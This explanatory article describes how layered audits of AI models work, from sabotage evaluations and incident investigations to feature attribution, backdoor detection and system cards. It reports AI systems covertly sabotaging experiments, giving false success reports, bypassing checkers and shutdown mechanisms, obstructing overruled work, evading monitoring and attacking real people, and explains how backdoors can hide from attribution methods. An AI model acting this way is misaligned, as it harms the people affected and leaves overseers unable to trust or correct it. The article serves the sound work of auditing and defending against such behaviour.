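# Layered investigations of AI models: how audits of behaviour and security are carried out

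## What a layered investigation of a model is

A layered investigation examines a trained AI model in several steps that use different methods, with each step guiding or checking another. AI companies run these investigations before they release a model and after an incident, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. Most of this work concerns large language models that act as agents, which write and run code, read files and send messages with little supervision. An alignment audit is an investigation into whether the model under study (the target model) has goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend.

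The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether a model that writes code for an AI company would sabotage the company's research on AI safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside such a company. The tasks included writing training data for another model and choosing which monitor should watch it, and each gave the model a chance to do the work badly on purpose. An AI judge flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People then read a sample of the flagged runs and concluded that all of them were false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a second-best choice.

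This is only weak evidence that these models do not sabotage research, for reasons that Souly and colleagues acknowledge. A model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping notice, or only in response to a trigger that nobody tried. The scenarios covered a small part of what a research assistant does. The models could also, when asked, tell the sabotage scenarios from records of real work, so they may have behaved well partly because they recognised that they were being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

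More runs of the same test would not resolve these doubts. UK AISI later expanded it to 297 scenarios and newer models from Anthropic, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. It also added a different kind of test, described in its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, in which the target model took over a job where the earlier reasoning and actions had already begun a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of inputs, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. This evidence is less direct, because a model may rarely inherit such a job in practice, but the first test could not have revealed this behaviour at any sample size.

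*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searched for failures and produced yet another result. It used a simulated laboratory in which the target model had objected to a training experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key data file with zeros, let the job run, and reported that it had completed successfully. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, one did so once and the rest never did. Several of them blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team, as Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. Whether the two findings conflict depends partly on whether open obstruction counts as sabotage, which investigators have to decide before they count cases.

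Even when investigators catch a model misbehaving, they may not know why it did so. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the code that monitors it, which either scheming or confusion could explain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the right fix depends on the cause. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval would probably stop a confused model, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around it. The same essay collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a milder explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

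### How it differs from a benchmark and from red-teaming

An audit measures a system against some claim, expectation or standard, which is roughly the definition adopted in *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026). A benchmark gives a score on a fixed set of tasks, and that score can miss what an audit is meant to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and found no significant difference between them and harmless models on capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

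Red teams attack or provoke a system to find failures, and their job is done once they have a failure to show. Auditors must also ask how common the failure is and what causes it. The work of Lynch and colleagues began as red-teaming and became an investigation when they ran the scenario 20 times on each model and compared the striking transcript with the others.

A layered investigation needs more than one method, however detailed any single method is. Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to one output, could be one step in a layered investigation if another step directs it or checks its result.

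### Three senses of "layer"

People who write about AI audits use "layer" and similar words for different things, one of which is a kind of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* lists four sources of evidence: a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Training data is another source. In *Probe based data attribution*, the company Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that had emerged in the OLMo 2 models during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It ranked the training examples by their suspected influence, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and retrained the model to see what changed.

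Combining kinds of evidence is useful because each has different weaknesses. According to Taylor, a researcher at AISI, a model's actions are enough on their own when the harmful act plainly incriminates it. Taylor calls written reasoning the most informative signal at present, but also one under heavy pressure. Methods that read a model's internals are promising but still immature, though they can reveal things the model doesn't write down. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers on model internals, describes a tool that translates activations into plain language and so detects evaluation awareness that the model never stated.

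"Layer" can also mean a level of the system. Diakopoulos separates the governance around an AI system, the model and the application that people use, a division that goes back to a 2023 proposal for auditing language models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts risks in nearly the same way, putting dangerous capabilities at the model level, access controls and logging at the system level, and board oversight at the governance level. One event can involve several levels. If a model attacks a stranger's computer during a test, its conduct is a matter for the model level, but the design of the test environment, which let it reach that computer, belongs to another level.

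Finally, an investigation can escalate from a broad search that takes little effort to a close study that takes much more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes that automatic monitors watch all of a company's internal coding agents and pass only the most suspicious incidents to human auditors or AI investigators. This works only if the monitors raise few false alarms, because each case takes so much work to investigate. OpenAI takes a similar approach in LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

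A layered investigation, as defined above, uses different kinds of evidence and usually involves escalation. Investigators choose separately which level of the system to examine, and most of the detailed work so far has been on the model.

### Access and evidence

The methods investigators can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, as any chat user can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited and requires no knowledge of its inner workings. White-box access also lets investigators read or change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations. For instance, an auditor with the weights can retrain the model slightly and check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

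In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box access permits far more scrutiny than black-box access. They add another category, outside-the-box access, which covers the training methods, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers cannot otherwise judge a clean result. Finding no problems is stronger evidence when the auditor could examine the model's internals.

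The basic unit of evidence is the transcript, which records a model's messages and actions during one run, along with its written reasoning if that was kept. In the transcript from the simulated laboratory, Gemini's misleading status report comes a few lines after written reasoning about whether to mention the zeros, which ends in a decision not to.

Thousands of transcripts are too many for people to produce and read by hand, so investigator agents do much of the work. These are AI models with tools and instructions to investigate a target model on their own. In Petri, an open-source tool that both AISI and Lynch and colleagues used, one model plays the users and the software around the target. This model can rewind the conversation and try another approach when the target refuses.

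To test how well an auditor, human or machine, can find hidden behaviours, researchers train a known behaviour into a model and see whether the auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes one model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another that is biased against the regulation of AI. An investigator agent found the bias against regulation by combining two methods, which is a small example of layering. It first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components that people can partly interpret, and found components related to AI governance and criticism of government. It then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed in its answers.

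### The usual sequence

Investigators differ in their habits, but the work tends to pass through six steps, each of which hands something to the next.

| Step | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Fix the question | A definition of what will count as the behaviour, and a list of the access required |
| Search widely | A few suspicious transcripts out of many |
| Form a hypothesis | A claim that makes predictions |
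| Confirm it by a second method | A finding that no longer rests on one tool, or a reason to go back and search again |
| Look for the cause | An explanation, with the conditions under which it should hold |
| Report | A conclusion with a stated confidence, for whoever decides on release or repair |

The order can change after an incident, when investigators start with the suspicious transcript and do the wide search later. This happened in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) on real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. It submitted a malicious change to a public software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

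In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) began from the fact that the model had called the people it was attacking "personas" in the transcript. This suggested the hypothesis that the model attacked them because it took them for simulated characters within the exercise. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

To test this, the investigators replayed the incident with altered information. Long-running agents periodically condense their earlier work into a summary. The investigators edited the summary from just before the attack, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real person on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the task. After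 about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued attacking in every sample. When the investigators added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The simple hypothesis therefore fails, and it took two methods to show this. With questions alone, the model would have seemed to understand the situation once it had the facts, and replays alone would not have shown whether it had taken the new facts in. The gap between models' answers and their actions depends on how the question is worded. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.

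To find the cause, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison. None of the invalid arguments they observed in any model's answers supported the conclusion that a real person was involved. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it arose because training favoured finishing the task. This explanation is a conjecture, because they had no access to details of the training.

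The investigators searched widely only after this. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, and the investigators decline to say how much of the drop reflects better conduct. They add that much of their evidence consists of the models' own written reasoning and answers to questions, but they still regard their main findings about Mythos 5 as sound.

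*Model Incrimination* describes a shorter version of this procedure, in which investigators read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. The paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. A case from Aditya and Gerson shows why a model's stated reasons are not enough. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model asked to improve a letter to investors, often disclosed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. Ethics was not the motive it cited most, but removing the ethically troubling content from the files reduced disclosure from 65% to 35% of runs, about three times the effect of any other single change.

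### The questions such work answers

Investigators ask what a model does, how often, under what conditions and why. One good transcript may be enough to show what a model does, but measuring how often it does it takes repeated runs, and small samples give only rough estimates. Lynch and colleagues use the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate 95% error bars. By that formula, 11 covert sabotages in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Their figures show that Gemini's behaviour recurs in that scenario. The figures do not support a ranking of the models, as the researchers say, especially because they had tuned the scenario on some models and not on others.

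Investigators test conditions by changing one thing at a time. For example, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the letter went to the company's board and in 11% when it went to landlords.

The hardest question is why a model acted as it did, including whether it made a mistake or knew that it was going against the user's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to commit a small change to a software library while a checker blocked the commit because of old errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the checker instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it also knew that the user would object, it should have tried to hide the workaround by choosing a narrower review of its work, but it never did.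 The paper attributes the workarounds to laziness and finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that the review test might have confused the model, or that the model might have recognised it as a test.

For security, investigators check whether the model contains a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Taylor counts isolated backdoors among the hardest things to find, because the model may have no awareness of them for an investigator to draw out. Investigators also check whether the model's safeguards hold, both against users who try to persuade the model to ignore them and against someone who retrains it.

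The records may not be trustworthy. Gemini's status report was false by omission, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors could not reliably tell sabotaged work from honest work even with the full research record. Still, most of the methods above are unavailable without a complete record. A replay requires at least the message history and snapshots of the file system, and if the model had been in contact with live websites, another model may have to simulate them.

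## What feature attribution shows when used alone

Feature attribution can score each pixel of an X-ray or each word of a prompt by how much it contributed to the output. The standard methods date from 2016 and 2017, when researchers mostly wanted to explain classifiers that label an image or estimate a risk. An investigator who finds strange behaviour in a language model's transcript might use them to find the passage in the prompt that triggered it.

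### How the scores work

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features of the input. Imagine that the features join the input one at a time, in some order, and that someone notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins. The score $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

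$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any set of features that leaves out $i$, $|F|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of features in those sets, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. Most models cannot accept an input with parts missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other data and averages the results. Twenty features give more than a million sets to try, so SHAP usually uses only a sample of them.

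Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up how steeply the output responds to feature $i$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

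Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of feature $i$ in each. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The expression inside the integral is the gradient, the rate at which the output $f$ changes with feature $i$ at that point on the line between them. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, whereas SHAP can work from outputs alone.

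Both methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For SHAP, the model's average output over a set of background data usually takes the place of $f(x')$.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had earlier proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The fitted weights of the simple model are the features' scores.

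### A model with a hidden trigger

Suppose a model's risk of writing insecure code is $f(x,t) = 0.2x + 0.7xt$, where $x$ is 1 if the user asks for code and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 if a hidden trigger is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A request for code carries a risk of 0.2 without the trigger and 0.9 with it. The trigger has no effect unless the user asks for code. The baseline is $(0,0)$, where the risk is zero.

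On the clean input $(1,0)$, adding $x$ raises the risk by 0.2 in either order, and $t$ stays at its baseline value. SHAP therefore gives $x$ a score of 0.2 and $t$ a score of 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the factor $t - t'$ is zero.

On $(1,1)$, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features join. If $x$ joins first, it adds 0.2 and $t$ then adds 0.7. If $t$ joins first, it adds nothing and $x$ then adds 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.55 for $x$ and 0.35 for $t$. Integrated gradients gives the same values. The line from the baseline runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. Along this line, the gradient for $x$ is $0.2 + 0.7\alpha$, which integrates to 0.55, and the gradient for $t$ is $0.7\alpha$, which integrates to 0.35.

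| Input $(x,t)$ | Output | Score of $x$ | Score of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The zero in the first row is correct because the trigger contributed nothing to that output, but it doesn't help an auditor find out whether the model has a trigger. Attribution flags the trigger only once someone has found an input that contains it, and in a real language model the trigger could be almost any string of text.

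A plain gradient, taken at the input itself, would do better in this example. At $(1,0)$ the gradient for $t$ is 0.7, so it reveals the trigger on a clean input. But this works only because the formula includes $t$ as an input and its output changes smoothly as $t$ rises from zero. If the output changed only once $t$ passed 0.5, the gradient for $t$ at $t=0$ would also be zero.

The scores in the second row are easy to misread because they are smaller than the effect of removing each feature. Removing the trigger, which scores 0.35, would lower the risk by 0.7, and removing the request for code, which scores 0.55, would lower it by 0.9. Most of the risk comes from the two features together, and attribution methods can divide that shared part differently. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$,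 while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

Real backdoored models show the same pattern as the table. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the word "brilliant" scored highest in a clean sentence, but when the trigger word "entirely" was present, "entirely" scored highest instead. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses this shift to defend a model already in service. The defence scores incoming sentences by combining gradients with attention weights (which measure how much the model draws on each word), then neutralises the most suspicious words. That could stop an attacker who uses the trigger, but an auditor examining the model before release may never see a prompt that contains it.

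### Tests on image and tabular models

People at first judged attribution largely by eye, so an explanation looked right if the highlighted pixels covered the bird in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the highlighting depended on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network for recognising objects in photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. Separately, they shuffled the labels in two smaller datasets and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If an explanation reflects what a model has learned, it should change greatly in both tests.

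Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced the same picture of the bird however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird stayed visible for much longer. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, makes similar pictures.

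The criticism of guided backpropagation may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the checks depends on the task and data. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. But a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

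Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a problem closer to an audit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut. In one dataset of hand X-rays, a hospital's tag appeared on every image of a child before puberty, so the model could use the tag instead of the bones. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. In the comparison models, which ignored the shortcuts, fewer than 10% of the images moved.

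The researchers then measured how closely each attribution map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The table gives the results for the hospital tag, in images that contained it.

| Method | Dataset | Models that rely on the tag | Models that ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
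| Integrated gradients | Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it. On the dog photographs, though, most highlighted it about as strongly when the model ignored it, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more. A high score on a suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked what a sound model's map looks like. All the methods failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. When the researchers used only images without the shortcut, as an auditor who didn't know about it would, no method conclusively revealed that a model was faulty.

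Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median of 4. Those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave it 3. This is an improvement, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Participants who saw the same kind of map and knew about possible shortcuts also gave it 3. The only group to reject the faulty model knew about the shortcuts and used a different kind of tool that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

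These results support using attribution to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal the user already suspects, with inputs that contain the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts too. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations of models with and without the shortcut, and an auditor may not have one without the shortcut to compare with.

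### The impossibility theorems

Better engineering may not remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines questions about how a model would respond to a small change in its input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature's value rose. It proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, no rule based only on a feature's score can guarantee better answers to these questions than random guessing. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but the theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

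A model with a single feature illustrates the cause of the problem. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, so the score depends only on the outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, the score is 0.5 whether the output is still rising at the input or has already peaked and is falling. Yet a small increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. The proof extends this to models with many features. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the score any value. Someone could therefore build a model that appears harmless when examined with these methods.

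The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that small range, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. The proof covers features that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that it also works for discrete features with more than a few values. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), so language models probably aren't exempt just because their inputs are discrete.

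Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the networks people train behave better than this worst-case result, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing when used to judge which direction a feature pushes the output and whether the output is sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, so the experiments are only suggestive about large language models.

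Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the input many times and observe the output. With ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't cover every word of a long prompt. But investigators can use it to test a few hypotheses, as in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident with edited summaries.

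Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed on these functions. In the trigger example, a score for the pair $(x,t)$ could include the 0.7 that neither feature produces alone.

### What changes with language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that noise can build up as gradient methods work across these steps. Methods that delete words may leave garbled text unlike anything the model saw in training. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the Shapley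 value's guarantees assume a fixed output, and show that whether those guarantees hold depends on the implementation.

Researchers can avoid the randomness by scoring the prompt against one fixed response, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does. To check whether the scores are right, they usually remove the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and see how much the response worsens, or keep only those parts and see how much of the response remains. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) ran both checks with whole sentences. Removal had a limited effect whichever attribution method was used to choose the sentences, because the models could write plausible text from memory. So when removal barely worsens a response, the scores might be wrong, or the model might have had a second source for the same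 facts.

Attribution is harder when a model reasons in writing, because a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each part of the generated text to what came before it and follows these links back to the prompt. On two question-answering datasets, this method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On maths problems, the average gain was 16%. Following the links may matter even more for an agent's transcript, which has many more intermediate steps than these tasks.

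### Attribution graphs

The term "attribution graph" more often refers to a map of steps inside the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this kind of graph in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers replaced the layers that process each token with a trained substitute made of components called features. Like the components of a sparse autoencoder, many of these features correspond to concepts that people can recognise. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features, of which only a small fraction were active on any one prompt.

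To build a graph for a prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, which control what information the model carries from one token to another. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The contributions that reach a feature add up exactly to its total input, so something like completeness holds at every step. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers therefore prune the graph, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

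In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes a substitute model, they treated the path as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

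The same paper includes a case close to an alignment audit. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the dialogue format. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. They also studied the model's habit of putting chocolate in recipes. They could see from the graph, but not from the answer, that most of the push towards chocolate came from a separate habit that training had fixed in the model, and only a little from the general goal of pleasing reward models.

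Scores for the words of a prompt could not have provided nearly this much. But Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal before they started, so the case doesn't show that a graph would have revealed it to someone who didn't. They also report that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Attribution graphs can fail for several reasons. They rely on a substitute for the original model, and even the largest substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of cases. Each graph includes corrections for the mismatch on its own prompt, but these corrections are unexplained, and in a disguised request for malware they made up almost all of the part of the graph covering the request. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so when Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second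 World War ended, the graph showed that it had marked option B as correct, but not how it had worked that out. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss a safeguard that failed to activate.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, and others have since tried to reduce the labour it requires. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, which Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also process images, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit. Another approach is to classify graphs by their shape. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer from documents they have looked up. It found that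 correct answers tend to have deep, well-connected graphs and unfaithful ones fragmented graphs, and it describes a network trained to tell the two apart. An investigator could use such a classifier to flag suspect answers without first guessing what was wrong with them.

Researchers also need interventions to check attribution scores, because a high score does not guarantee that a feature controls the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. In a late layer of one model, three features ranked among the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts containing the trigger. The paper uses these features to illustrate why attribution and intervention should be treated separately. Features in late layers can score highly because they help produce the French words, even when changing them does not control the backdoor.

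Even when several attribution methods agree, their results still need to be tested by intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from SHAP and three other methods with the measured effects of changing the components of a sparse autoencoder. Most of the apparent links between scores and effects disappeared after statistical correction, and methods that agreed with each other were no more likely to agree with the measured effects. The scores were well above chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had added to a text, but they failed to locate places where the researchers had removed it.

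### Its place in an investigation

Attribution is still useful for local questions. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient calculations to score every feature of an input, while the brute-force test above needs about 20,000 runs for ten features. If a coding agent has done something alarming after reading hundreds of pages, investigators can use a ranking of the passages to decide which to edit first when they rerun the model. The ranking can be fairly rough, because the reruns will expose its mistakes. Helping investigators form hypotheses is probably attribution's most valuable use.

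Attribution can also support the confirmation step if investigators already suspect a phrase or signal. They would put it in the input, compute its score, and compare that with its score in a model they have reason to believe ignores it. If they suspect that later training introduced a backdoor, they might use the model from before that training. The dog photographs show why this comparison matters. Even then, removing the phrase and checking whether the behaviour stops gives firmer evidence.

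Attribution needs an input on which the behaviour already occurs, so investigators have to use other methods to search widely for the behaviour. Some methods that search for triggers directly avoid this limitation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that reads a trigger from the changes in a model's weights, without a prompt that contains the trigger. Attribution also cannot establish how often a behaviour occurs. Word scores may show that a model acted because of a particular sentence, but a confused model and a scheming one could both respond to that sentence. An attribution graph might distinguish the two if it captures the relevant features, but investigators would then have to suppress those features to check the graph.

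## How Anthropic and OpenAI examine a model before release

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and their results. The results also help the company decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Unlike capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, these evaluations measure what it tends to do. For example, asking for the right dose of a medicine is harmless, but a careless answer could hurt the user, and the evaluation scores the answer.

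### The steps of Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The next month, Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cybersecurity test. Few pre-release assessments have had their conclusions tested so directly.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model. Anthropic gave Mythos to vetted partners and released Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Tests on Mythos therefore show how the model behaves without the extra safeguards, while tests on Fable show what ordinary customers get. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final version of the model. The alignment assessment alone takes up about 120 pages.

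The examination starts with pilot use, when a limited group works with the model before release. Anthropic gathers casual reports from these users and runs automated checks on the records. The card's chapter on AI research gives examples of failures that real work can expose. Mythos 5 declared a production release healthy without checking it properly, and in another case said it had tested work end to end when it hadn't. Once it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Pilot use is as close to real conditions as a company can get before release, but it covers only the tasks that early users happen to bring.

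The next step is a review of training data. Such a review can draw on the model's internals, as it did for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of that model's card, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find components that represented concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used these components to flag some of them. Without the flags, a reader would mostly have to guess which transcripts to examine.

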